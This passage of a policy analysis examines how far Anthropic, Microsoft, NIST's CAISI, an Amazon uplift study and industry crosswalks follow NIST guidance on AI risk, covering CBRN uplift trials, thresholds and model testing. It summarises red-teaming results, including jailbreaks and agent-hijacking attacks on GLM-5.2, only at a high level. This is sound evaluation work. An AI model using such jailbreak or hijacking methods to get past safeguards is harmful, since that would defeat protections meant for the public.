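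In March 2024 Anthropic wrote that it took concrete steps to develop and deploy AI responsibly, "drawing on guidance from" the AI RMF, and named all four functions. The steps it listed were:

- documenting permitted uses, limitations and risks
- red-teaming its systems and testing them on benchmarks
- giving people access gradually
- monitoring for harmful use, with human checks on the automated monitors
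- updating models to resist newly found risks

These steps fit the four functions reasonably well. For example, red-teaming helps measure risk, and gradual access helps manage it. But Anthropic didn't match any step to a function or name a numbered subcategory, so the sentence is a general claim of alignment. Most of the steps are also common practice, and a company could have adopted them without the AI RMF.

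The card's section on catastrophic risk does not use the AI RMF. Anthropic bases the tests in that section on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says overlaps with its White House commitments, the red-teaming guidance in the 2023 executive order, and guidance published alongside the first AI Safety Summit. Anthropic also bases the severe-risk tests in the Opus 5.5 card on company policies. Because Anthropic had no AI RMF wording on these risks to keep or drop, a later card's omission of the sentence on release decisions would be weak evidence that the biological tests changed.

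### What Anthropic tested before NIST published its guidance

For Claude 3, Anthropic tested a version of its largest model that refused fewer requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. It asked the model questions about harmful biology and ran a human uplift trial in which participants had only Google, the model without safeguards, or the model with safeguards. Participants using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate than the Google group and took less time, while those using it with safeguards did no better than the Google group on either measure.

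Anthropic had two early-warning thresholds. The model would have crossed the first if people below expert level had more than 25% higher accuracy on a set of advanced questions with the model than with Google alone. It would have crossed the second if it scored 25% higher than Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets. It crossed neither. If it had, Anthropic would have held discussions with experts and reviewed transcripts extensively, but would not have automatically assigned a higher risk level.

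Anthropic doesn't specify whether the increases in the thresholds are relative or in percentage points. If people using only Google answer 40% of the questions correctly, a relative increase of 25% would bring them to 50%, while an increase of 25 percentage points would bring them to 65%.

The Profile's CBRN actions and the misuse drafts cover much of the same ground:

| What NIST later recommended | What the Claude 3 card contains |
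|---|---|
| A plan for CBRN and cyber tests, and for responding to them, before development (GV-1.3-003) | Tests and a response, but no date for the biological thresholds |
| Minimum thresholds for deployment (GV-1.3-002) | Two early-warning thresholds that lead to a review |
| A comparison with tools attackers already have | A control group using Google |
| Strong elicitation, with any shortfall taken into account | Several rounds of elicitation, and a warning that some results may be too low |
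| Cheaper tests that compare a new model with one already studied | A comparison with Claude 2.1 |
| Details of the testers' expertise, resources and time | "Sub-expert-level" participants, with no group sizes or time limit |
| A method described well enough to reproduce | No questions, scores or number of questions from the trial |
| A check for test questions in the training data | No such check for the biological questions |
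| Coverage of all CBRN risks (the Profile) | Biological tests only |

Every match in the table predates the Profile and both misuse drafts, so those documents can't have prompted it. Anthropic used vocabulary that NIST later used, calling uplift trials "highly informative measures of marginal risk". In its tests of whether the model could act autonomously, Anthropic sometimes used simplified tasks that were "strictly easier" than the full ones. NIST's misuse guidance later made this a rule for red teams' proxy tasks.

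The gaps are mostly in reporting. Anthropic may well have recorded the size of each group and the time people spent, but a reader of the card can't tell whether the trial was large enough to detect a worrying effect. A reader could expect NIST's guidance to visibly change this reporting in later cards.

### What later Claude cards added

Later cards filled some of the gaps. The Anthropic card that lists CAISI's red-teaming has separate headings for chemical risks and for radiological and nuclear risks. It also lists an uplift trial in virology, red-teaming by experts, and a test of whether the model can help people get around the screening of DNA orders. The wider coverage fits the Profile's CBRN category. But Anthropic could have widened its tests without the Profile, since it was already using the term "CBRN" in the Claude 3 card, both for its automated detection of dangerous prompts and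 for tasks on which it wanted to improve elicitation.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, gives much more detail about participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, quotes results from an exercise with two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored above three out of ten for feasibility.

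This is close to what NIST asks for. Anthropic gives the number of participants, a time limit and some information about their expertise, and reports both the best and overall results, as the second misuse draft recommends. The Claude 3 card gives no group sizes, time limit or best result, so those additions pass the tests for date and earlier version.

They do less well on specificity and on ruling out other causes. MCNAIR's review of the chemical and biological assessment in the Mythos 5.1 card notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. That explains why Anthropic would recruit experts and care about the best report, since one workable design for a new weapon would matter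 more than the average result. By then Anthropic also had more than two years' experience of uplift trials, and its staff could have learned from them what to report.

In another respect, the newer results are harder to judge. For Claude 3, Anthropic published a number that would trigger a review, though it was ambiguous. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The quoted figures also rely on the judgment of participants and graders, whereas the Claude 3 trial compared people with and without the model. Part of the explanation may be in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on the company's updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

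Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 hadn't reached CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already assessed. NIST's January 2025 draft recommends such comparisons, so citing it would be accurate, but NIST didn't originate the practice, since Anthropic had compared Claude 3 with Claude 2.1 before the draft appeared.

Anthropic also releases its newest model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. This fits NIST's advice to match the form of release to the risk, though the idea of staged release is older than the misuse drafts.

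### Microsoft's pledge to implement the AI RMF

Microsoft made a more definite promise about the AI RMF than Anthropic did. On 19 July 2023 it published 14 voluntary commitments, the fourth of which was to implement the AI RMF across the company and attest to its alignment with the framework in customer contracts. A statement in a contract could carry more legal risk than a sentence in a report.

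It's less clear how much Microsoft had to change to keep the promise. It had helped develop the AI RMF and described its own Responsible AI Standard as already "closely aligned" with the framework. Microsoft first wrote that standard in 2019 and published a revised version in 2022, before NIST released the AI RMF, so the similarity could reflect Microsoft's influence on NIST as much as the reverse.

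Microsoft also had a commercial reason to support the AI RMF. It proposed that federal agencies buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers that had attested to a minimum level of implementation, which a new NIST office could set. Without a minimum level, each company decides for itself what alignment with the AI RMF means. A supplier whose internal rules already matched the AI RMF would have easily met the purchasing condition.

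The same document shows how easily a company can arrange its work under NIST headings. Microsoft grouped its cybersecurity commitments by the functions in a draft of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and repeated commitments from elsewhere in the document where they seemed to fit. It put its AI RMF pledge under "Govern" and its promise of an annual transparency report under "Respond", although an annual report is not a response to any particular incident.

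Three months later, in its response to the UK government's request for AI safety policies, Microsoft (2023) described nine areas of practice, including red-teaming, information sharing and the security of model weights. It said it used the terms "map, measure, manage, and govern" throughout to show how it was carrying out its pledge. Microsoft also applied these terms to several practices that predated the pledge, and it disclosed their dates. It had set up its AI Red Team in 2018 and established the process for a joint safety board with OpenAI in 2021. The board reviewed frontier models, including GPT-4, before release.

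### What changed in Microsoft's testing

Microsoft announced some changes to its testing in its response to the UK government. It was introducing consistent red-teaming of all high-risk generative AI products by its independent AI Red Team. It was also preparing to hire outside experts to attack any highly capable models it might train itself, a plan it linked to its July commitment on red-teaming rather than the one on the AI RMF. It had also updated its threat-modelling guidance, an update it credited to its own continuing research on threats to AI.

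The AI RMF became more prominent in later reports. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) names four consecutive parts of its first chapter after the framework's functions and says these functions guide how Microsoft develops and deploys AI. The "Govern" part describes new policies, but Microsoft attributes them to sources other than the AI RMF. The company set requirements for model development as part of preparing for new regulation, including the EU AI Act, and its safety framework developed from its Seoul commitments.

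Microsoft's account of the EU law shows much more clearly how a rule led to changes in practice. The law bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring. Microsoft wrote screening questions about the banned uses for its engineering teams, and experts reviewed the answers. It kept the questions in its internal review software for new systems and added an explicit ban on social scoring to its code of conduct for business customers.

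Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed in April 2025 under a voluntary OECD scheme, gives more detail on testing. In 2024 Microsoft extended its automated tests to two new risks: false or harmful output about elections, and the reproduction of protected material such as song lyrics and licensed code. It also broadened its tests of images and began transcribing audio conversations so its existing tests could check the text.

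The two new risks resemble the Profile's entries on information integrity and intellectual property, and NIST published the Profile in July 2024, early enough to have influenced Microsoft. But Microsoft connects the election tests with its work on the 2024 elections, and a company that sells software for generating text, images and code has its own good reasons to check for copied material. Microsoft had also formalised a set of internal requirements for generative AI in 2023, before the Profile was published.

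### NIST's vocabulary in the Hiroshima report

The OECD asks companies on its form about "risk identification and evaluation". In its answer, Microsoft adds "mapping and measurement" in brackets as an equivalent. The tests it describes would be the same under either pair of terms, so its use of NIST's terms here is little evidence of NIST's influence.

The form also has a question about which standards and best practices a company uses, a natural place to cite the Profile. Microsoft's answer includes the Frontier Model Forum's briefs, tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, four ISO security standards, and a specification from C2PA, a coalition that develops ways to record where an image or video came from.

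A citation of the Profile would need dates beside it to mean much, because Microsoft was already working in all four areas on which NIST's working group had concentrated:

| Focus of the Profile (July 2024) | Microsoft's earlier practice | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Responsible AI Standard | 2019, revised in 2022 |
| Content provenance | Plan to mark AI-generated images using the C2PA specification | 2023 |
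| Testing before deployment | AI Red Team; joint safety board with OpenAI | 2018; 2021 |
| Incident disclosure | Response phase in its secure development process, later applied to AI | Mid-2000s |

In July 2023, Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before it began training any highly capable model, which resembles action GV-1.3-003 in the Profile. Microsoft's plan would cover safeguards during training, while NIST's covers tests for CBRN and cyber risks. If Microsoft added those tests after July 2024, the Profile might explain the addition, but it couldn't explain the earlier decision to plan before training.

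## Do evaluators follow the NIST guidance when they test models?

CAISI is part of NIST, which wrote the misuse drafts, and its testing follows much of the second draft's advice without citing it. In its July 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI tries to bring out the model's best performance and reports margins of error, but it doesn't estimate how much risk the model adds. CAISI's newer guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, suits this kind of testing better, and an international network of government testers already builds on it. Amazon's large study of CBRN uplift does cite the second misuse draft, though most of the study's design probably came from elsewhere.

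The draft has advice for evaluators as well as developers. NIST suggests that outside evaluators pay particular attention to Objectives 1, 4, 5 and 6, which cover identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring misuse. An evaluator that followed the advice on measurement would elicit a model's full capabilities, compare the model with what attackers already have, and explain what the results leave uncertain.

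### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) cites neither the Profile nor the misuse drafts. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. The assessment covers the model's general and cyber capabilities, its safeguards, and its resistance to hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. For descriptions of several older benchmarks, the report refers readers to CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. NIST's evaluation of a third Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also refers readers to the DeepSeek report for details of method.

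CAISI followed much of the second draft of AI 800-1's advice on elicitation. For the capability tests, it used versions of three US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would hide less of what the models could do. It ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommended, and reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly.

CAISI also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one set of competition problems and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%, so a loss of five points would have put GLM-5.2 behind. CAISI doesn't specify whether the US models got an equally helpful prompt.

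In other respects CAISI did not push GLM-5.2 to its maximum performance. It does not report training the model further, although attackers could do so because the weights are public. Nor does it report an estimate of what attackers with more time could achieve. CAISI also says its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budgets.

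CAISI's two cyber tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave very different results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards). But it never refused during ten tasks that asked it to work step by step towards an exploit for a known flaw in browser software. The first test alone would have made the model look much safer. The second test resembles the draft's recommendation that red teams pursue a goal in realistic conditions.

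For biology, CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore score as well as a detailed right one. The test is reasonable for checking whether a model refuses, but it can't measure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI mainly uses the leading US and Chinese models over time as baselines for GLM-5.2, rather than the tools attackers already have. It concludes that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) in overall capabilities and to Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) in cyber capabilities.

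For misuse, the best earlier open-weight model would be a more useful baseline, because attackers could already run it without a company's safeguards. In CAISI's tests on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 succeeded 39.3% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open-weight model, scored about 32%, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks. CAISI has no DeepSeek score on the other main cyber benchmark. It concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released, which implies some added risk. But CAISI doesn't describe a threat profile or estimate how many more attacks might succeed.

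CAISI's assignment explains much of this choice. Its 2025 DeepSeek report was part of the AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks, and NIST summarised the results under performance, cost, security and adoption. The later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 found that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. NIST also found that V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than a comparable US model, depending on the benchmark. These comparisons are mostly about competition between countries, and AI 800-1 gives little advice on that.

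CAISI follows the draft most closely on uncertainty, at least the statistical kind, and gives standard errors for almost every benchmark score. For example, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points on CTF-Archive. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the two scores are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

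pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points weaker would solve it about 9% of the time (odds of one to ten). CAISI fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and shows 95% confidence intervals.

These intervals don't account for the possibility that results on hacking challenges poorly predict real attacks. Under the draft, evaluators should analyse how their test tasks relate to the misuse they are worried about. CAISI gives short caveats instead, such as a warning that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

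Most of the parts that match are standard practice, so it's hard to attribute them to the draft. The closest match is in CAISI's hijacking test. CAISI used one set of examples to choose the best of 31 public attacks for each model, then measured success on another set. The draft recommends a similar separation for choosing the software around an agent. But machine learning researchers have long used separate data for selection and measurement, and NIST cites METR for the advice.

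### Has AI 800-2 taken over from the misuse drafts?

AI 800-2, which CAISI released in draft in January 2026, is much closer to the tests CAISI runs on Chinese models. It covers automated benchmarks, from choosing them to reporting the results. NIST names outside evaluators among the draft's main intended readers and says the practices reflect CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with leading US organisations. The announcement of the draft doesn't mention AI 800-1.

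CAISI then added a report on statistics, AI 800-3. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes it as a way to improve the validity of benchmark results. The researchers tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, their statistical models estimated uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods and also showed how difficult each question was. The method is closely related to the item response theory in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, but that report cites neither AI 800-2 nor AI 800-3. Since CAISI didn't cite even its current guidance on benchmarks there, the lack of a citation to AI 800-1 is weak evidence about whether its staff use that draft.

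Other government testers do cite AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from a group of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. The guide names AI 800-2 as the most notable of the documents it builds on, and credits it for three principles of test design:

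- **Comparability.** Evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way. They can vary the prompts if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.
- **External validity.** The test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model.
- **Cost control.** Evaluators should choose enough questions and repeated runs for reliable results within their budget.

This citation refers to a specific method and is more precise than any reference to the AI RMF in the developers' safety frameworks. But the United States is a member of the network and may have introduced its own text, which weakens the citation as evidence of influence. The guide also contains advice but no test results, so it can't show that an evaluator changed a test.

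AI 800-2 has taken over only part of the misuse drafts' role. It overlaps with their advice on automated tests in Objective 4, but not with their advice on threat profiles or protecting model weights. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies. For uplift studies, the network refers readers to RAND, even though the second misuse draft has a section on designing them. SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift that NIST released in November 2026, may be the replacement for that section.

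### The Amazon study that cites the misuse draft

The clearest use of AI 800-1 in a test comes from researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria for deciding whether a model gives non-experts significant help with CBRN weapons. The researchers then applied the criteria to an unnamed model before its release.

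They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 participants. (The group sizes in their results table add up to 531.) Most had a little relevant education, such as one college course in chemistry. Each wrote a plan for a fictional attack, with a fixed target and budget, in one of three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
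| Crossover | Planned with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control only | Planned with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Model only | Planned with the model | Did not take part |

Comparing the model-only group with everyone who used a search engine on the first day shows whether the model helps people create a plan. Comparing the crossover group's two days is meant to show whether it helps them improve one. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from four more hours of work.

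Experts graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which ones involved the model. An increase counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Requiring this in both gives some protection against the weakness in the second comparison.

Gupta and colleagues also used past plots as the standard for judging whether the plans were reliable enough to worry about. In a database of 387 chemical plots, for example, the plotters used the agent in 214 (55%) and caused 100 or more casualties in 11 (3%).

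| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level ratings | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological plans met every criterion. Their delivery threshold was the lowest of the four and is based on three cases out of 42. The chemical plans would also have passed that threshold. Gupta and colleagues mainly describe the radiological uplift as help with creating plans, although their rule requires improvement in both comparisons. Amazon then added training data to address the problem and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

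### Did any step come from the draft?

Gupta and colleagues cite the second misuse draft in two places. The citation in their review of earlier work is another method-specific one. They write that the draft "argues that evaluations should mimic expected usage contexts" and that their scenarios apply this principle through standard attacker profiles and resource limits.

The second citation is in a crosswalk that compares the paper's criteria with the draft and five developers' safety frameworks. The crosswalk lists the draft as an explicit match for the chain of tasks leading to an attack and for the range of CBRN weapons, but as only a partial match for expert-level instruction, scientific instruction and reliability.

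The researchers say they drew the criteria from requirements that developers' frameworks largely share. Amazon's framework seems to have influenced the wording most. It already used the terms "non-subject matter expert" and "interactive instruction", and according to the crosswalk it is the only one of the six documents with an explicit reliability criterion for CBRN weapons. The realistic scenarios could also plausibly have come from a source other than NIST. One of the researchers, Gary Ackerman, had co-written a 2021 paper introducing the database of past plots, so the team had little need for NIST to suggest studying how real attackers behave.

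The draft's more detailed advice on uplift studies is a better test of influence:

| Advice in the second misuse draft | What Gupta and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Compare with tools attackers already have, including AI models | Compared with a search engine |
| Look closely at the best performers | Compared average scores |
| Check participants' skills with a test rather than relying on what they report | Used a survey, then vetted each person by hand |
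| Recruit enough people to rule out a worrying effect, and explain the calculation | Recruited a large sample, but published no such calculation |
| If time is short, narrow the task or allow more time | Told graders not to mark down brief plans |
| Have experts grade without knowing who used the model | Did so |

The first row matters most because the study measures the model's "uplift" against a baseline of no AI. The marginal risk, as the draft defines it, could be much smaller if attackers could get similar help from an existing model.

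The second row also matters, because the average will barely change if one participant in 50 produces an excellent plan with the model and the rest do no better than before.

The study clearly follows only one of these six recommendations, blind grading, which is common in many kinds of research. Control groups were not new either. Gupta and colleagues list 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI that compared people with and without a model. The draft may have encouraged them to build detailed scenarios, but they probably used it more to justify their design than to develop it.

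### Which yardstick do METR and other assessors use?

Outside organisations also assess developers' policies, and they now use the EU code as a standard more often than the NIST guidance. In the November 2025 version of its example framework, METR uses one label for text derived from the EU code or the EU AI Act, another for text derived from SB 53, and a third for everything else, including example methods and best practices. NIST has no label, so any idea METR took from NIST would fall under the third.

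Some of METR's example methods can be traced to other sources. In the August 2025 version, METR sets a cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. It cites research on measuring cyber capabilities for this threshold, and uses RAND's level 3 as the goal for protecting the weights of a model that reaches it.

The Future of Life Institute likewise organised its November 2025 comparison of developers around the EU code. These choices are better evidence of what assessors expect developers to comply with than of how assessors would design a test. METR wrote its example mainly to help developers draft a framework under the code, so the missing label doesn't show that METR's testers ignore NIST guidance.

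NIST's ideas could still reach such frameworks indirectly. METR's imaginary developer uses information from the international network when it looks for new risks, and that network now bases part of its advice on AI 800-2.

### Evaluators helped to write the advice

Evaluators may also have little reason to cite the misuse drafts because much of the advice on testing came from them. In the endnotes to the second draft, NIST credits several of the organisations that might otherwise be expected to cite it:

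| Point in the January 2025 draft | Evaluators' work that NIST cites |
|---|---|
| Choose an agent's software on practice tasks, separate from the test | METR's guidelines on elicitation |
| Standard software exists for testing agents | Inspect, from the UK AI Safety Institute; Vivaria, from METR |
| Models do better with the tools experts use | Joint US and UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |
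| More computing during a test can improve results | The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Measure risk against what attackers already have | RAND's 2024 study of biological attack planning |

The joint tests are the clearest case of practice coming before guidance. The US and UK institutes published the results in November and December 2024, after the first draft and weeks before the second. The institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software. The second draft cites this finding to support its advice on giving models tools, so it can't have prompted the tests, although the first draft might have influenced them.

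METR may have influenced AI 800-1 more directly. According to the news aggregator Pulse Augur, METR commented on AI 800-1 and asked for more guidance on elicitation and stronger safeguards. If METR was responding to the first draft, its comment could help explain why NIST asked for stronger elicitation in the second draft, though other commenters could have made the same request.

This makes a missing citation from METR or RAND hard to interpret. If METR cited AI 800-1 for its elicitation methods, it would partly be citing its own guidelines indirectly. CAISI's staff can also give advice in person, as NIST's experts did when they helped xAI decide what its filters should block.

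Shared authorship doesn't explain everything, however, because NIST also asked for things it doesn't credit to evaluators, such as a comparison of past risk predictions with what later happened. If an evaluator began asking developers for records of their predictions after January 2025, that would be better evidence of the draft's influence than if it elicited a model's capabilities well. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report contains no such comparison, but an outside tester could make one only if the developer had recorded its predictions and was willing to share them.

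## How do industry bodies map existing practice onto NIST categories?

Industry bodies usually map existing practice onto NIST categories by comparing the text of a NIST recommendation with that of a control companies may already have, and judging how far the two overlap. One detailed mapping of the Profile, from March 2026, matches a NIST action on testing for weapons risks to a control that never mentions weapons. The Frontier Model Forum instead describes its members' methods in its own terms, mostly without reference to NIST. A team at Berkeley has turned the AI RMF into instructions for frontier developers, and following them takes more than matching one document to another.

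### How a crosswalk is made

The Secure Controls Framework (SCF) is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that companies use to deal with many laws and standards at once. Its controls begin with the words "Mechanisms exist to" and describe something an organisation should have in place. The SCF's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) matches the Profile's actions to these controls. A company that uses the SCF can look up which NIST actions it may already have covered.

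The method comes from NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which describes several ways to record how the ideas in one document relate to those in another. When the draft came out, NIST (2023) said it hoped to build a single system of concepts linking cybersecurity and privacy documents. The method compares documents, so it can be used without visiting a company. The SCF applied NIST's method in the 2026 mapping, but the judgments are its own.

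In the version that the SCF uses, the mapper treats each passage as a set and picks one of five relationships:

- **Equal:** the NIST item and the control cover the same ground.
- **Subset of:** the NIST item falls entirely within the control.
- **Superset of:** the control falls entirely within the NIST item.
- **Intersects with:** they share some ground, and each also covers something else.
- **No relationship:** they share nothing.

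The mapper also records whether the match is based on wording, meaning or function (what carrying out the two items would achieve). The SCF adds a score from 0 to 10 for the strength of the relationship.

The first 32 actions in the mapping belong to the Govern function. Twenty-four of them only intersect with SCF controls, four are a subset of at least one control, and four have no match. The strength scores seem to involve a good deal of judgment. For example, GV-2.1-004 and GV-4.1-002 are both subsets of the same governance control, but the first scores 10 and the second 5, and the SCF gives no reason for the difference.

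Other mappings are much coarser. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, maps its layers only to the four functions of NIST's AI RMF. Almost any risk practice will fit at least one of these functions, so a match at that level is not very informative.

### One row of the mapping

Action GV-1.3-003 in the Profile covers planning tests for CBRN and offensive cyber risks before developing a highly capable model. The SCF maps this action as a subset of control AAT-10, with a functional rationale and a relationship strength of 10. AAT-10 calls for practices to test, evaluate, validate and verify AI so that an organisation can check security, resilience and compliance throughout a system's life.

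The two texts have less in common than a score of 10 suggests:

| What GV-1.3-003 asks for | What AAT-10 has on it |
|---|---|
| A test plan | Testing practices, with no mention of a plan |
| A policy for responding to the results | Nothing |
| Both in place before development | Testing "throughout the lifecycle" |
| Periodic evaluation | Testing "throughout the lifecycle" |
| Tests for CBRN and offensive cyber risks | Nothing specific |

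"Subset of" makes sense if it refers to activities. Any company that writes a CBRN test plan is doing work that belongs under AAT-10, but a company can do plenty of AI testing without testing for CBRN risks.

An auditor is more likely to take the row to mean that a company which satisfies AAT-10 also satisfies GV-1.3-003, but the wording of the two items is enough to show that this is wrong. Suppose a company regularly tests its customer service chatbot for data leaks and keeps good records. It could reasonably report that AAT-10 is in place, and the crosswalk would then map AAT-10 to a NIST action on weapons that the company has never considered.

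Even a perfect match between the texts would not show what developers do in practice, because the row lists no company, date, test result or decision. Someone still has to check whether a particular developer has a plan, when it wrote one, and whether it has ever followed it.

Some of the nearby matches are weaker, and the SCF marks them as such. GV-1.3-002 recommends minimum thresholds that a model must meet before release. The SCF matches it, at strength 5, to controls on measuring the performance of a company's security programme, including key performance indicators. GV-1.3-007, on planning how to halt a dangerous system, intersects with a control that covers responding to AI risks but doesn't mention halting a system.

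Fourteen of the first 32 actions in the mapping match AAT-01, the SCF's general control on AI governance. AAT-01 calls for policies on mapping, measuring and managing AI risks that are "in place, transparent and implemented effectively", which is almost word for word the AI RMF's description of Govern 1. The SCF evidently took the control from NIST, so a match with NIST's later guidance is expected. A broad governance control would probably match fewer of the Profile's actions on measurement.

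Using one catalogue as a hub can also link unrelated requirements. Companies like the SCF because they can describe a control once and use it to answer several standards. But two requirements that each "intersect with" the same control don't necessarily intersect with each other. The control on performance indicators overlaps with the Profile's release thresholds, and it would also overlap with a rule that companies must track how many employees fall for phishing emails. A chain of crosswalks would then connect the phishing rule to the release thresholds, even though they have nothing to do with each other.

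### What the unmatched rows expose

The rows without a match are arguably the most useful part of the mapping. GV-1.6-003 lists what a company should record about each generative AI system in its inventory, including where the data came from, which underlying model the system uses, who oversees it, and known problems from bug tracking or public incident databases. The SCF matches its controls that require an inventory to the two actions before this one, but its entry for GV-1.6-003 is "No applicable SCF control". An auditor who relied on the SCF alone could therefore confirm that a company has an inventory without checking whether it includes known problems.

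GV-1.3-001 has no match either. It lists factors for sorting generative AI systems into risk tiers, such as possible malicious use, psychological effects on users, and harm to fundamental rights.

These are gaps in the SCF's catalogue, and a company that uses the SCF may already do both things. Some gaps may also come from NIST's wording. Both actions are instructions to "consider" a list of items, which are hard to match to a control about whether a mechanism exists.

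### The consortium's reporting template

A crosswalk would be more informative if companies filled in their actual practices. The AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and civil society organisations that NIST set up to work on AI measurement, tried something similar with a voluntary reporting template for the Profile. Organisations would use the template to share data and analysis on how they manage risk. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) reports that members heard "key findings" on it in December 2024. Generative AI risk management was one of the consortium's five areas of work, alongside synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security.

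NIST's announcement doesn't include the template's questions, the findings, or the names of any organisations that tried it. The meeting was for members only, according to a member company's post, *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024). The template is therefore good evidence that NIST wanted companies to report against the Profile, but not that any developer did so or changed anything as a result.

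Meta's policy programme, Open Loop, offers a better record of companies trying out NIST's guidance on generative AI. Its November 2024 report covers companies that had analysed the draft guidance and "started to operationalize" it. The programme also set out to gather evidence on current practices and send feedback to NIST. But the companies were working with a draft, and "started" could mean they had only held a meeting or had already introduced a new procedure.

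In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. None of the task group descriptions mentions the reporting template. The closest is the group on AI documentation cards, which will write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests, drawing on existing practice and community comments. NIST had already drafted templates for datasets and models, and planned to revise them and submit them to a standards organisation, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A documentation card could give outsiders more to check than a crosswalk.

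Consortium work may also influence developers without leaving a citation. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains that members who sign the 2026 agreement may make only one fixed public statement about the consortium. That statement describes the collaboration in general terms, so a member could not use it to report, for example, that it changed its virology test after a task group meeting. Members can ask NIST to clear an opinion piece, but a company writing a system card on a tight schedule might well not mention the consortium.

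### The Frontier Model Forum writes its own categories

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group that commented on the first draft of NIST AI 800-1, began a series of technical reports on safety frameworks in April 2025. NIST had released the second draft three months earlier, so the Forum had time to use it.

The first report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), sets out three common ways to find out whether a model has dangerous capabilities. All three have a counterpart in NIST's draft:

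| The Forum's term | What testers do | Similar advice in the second misuse draft |
|---|---|---|
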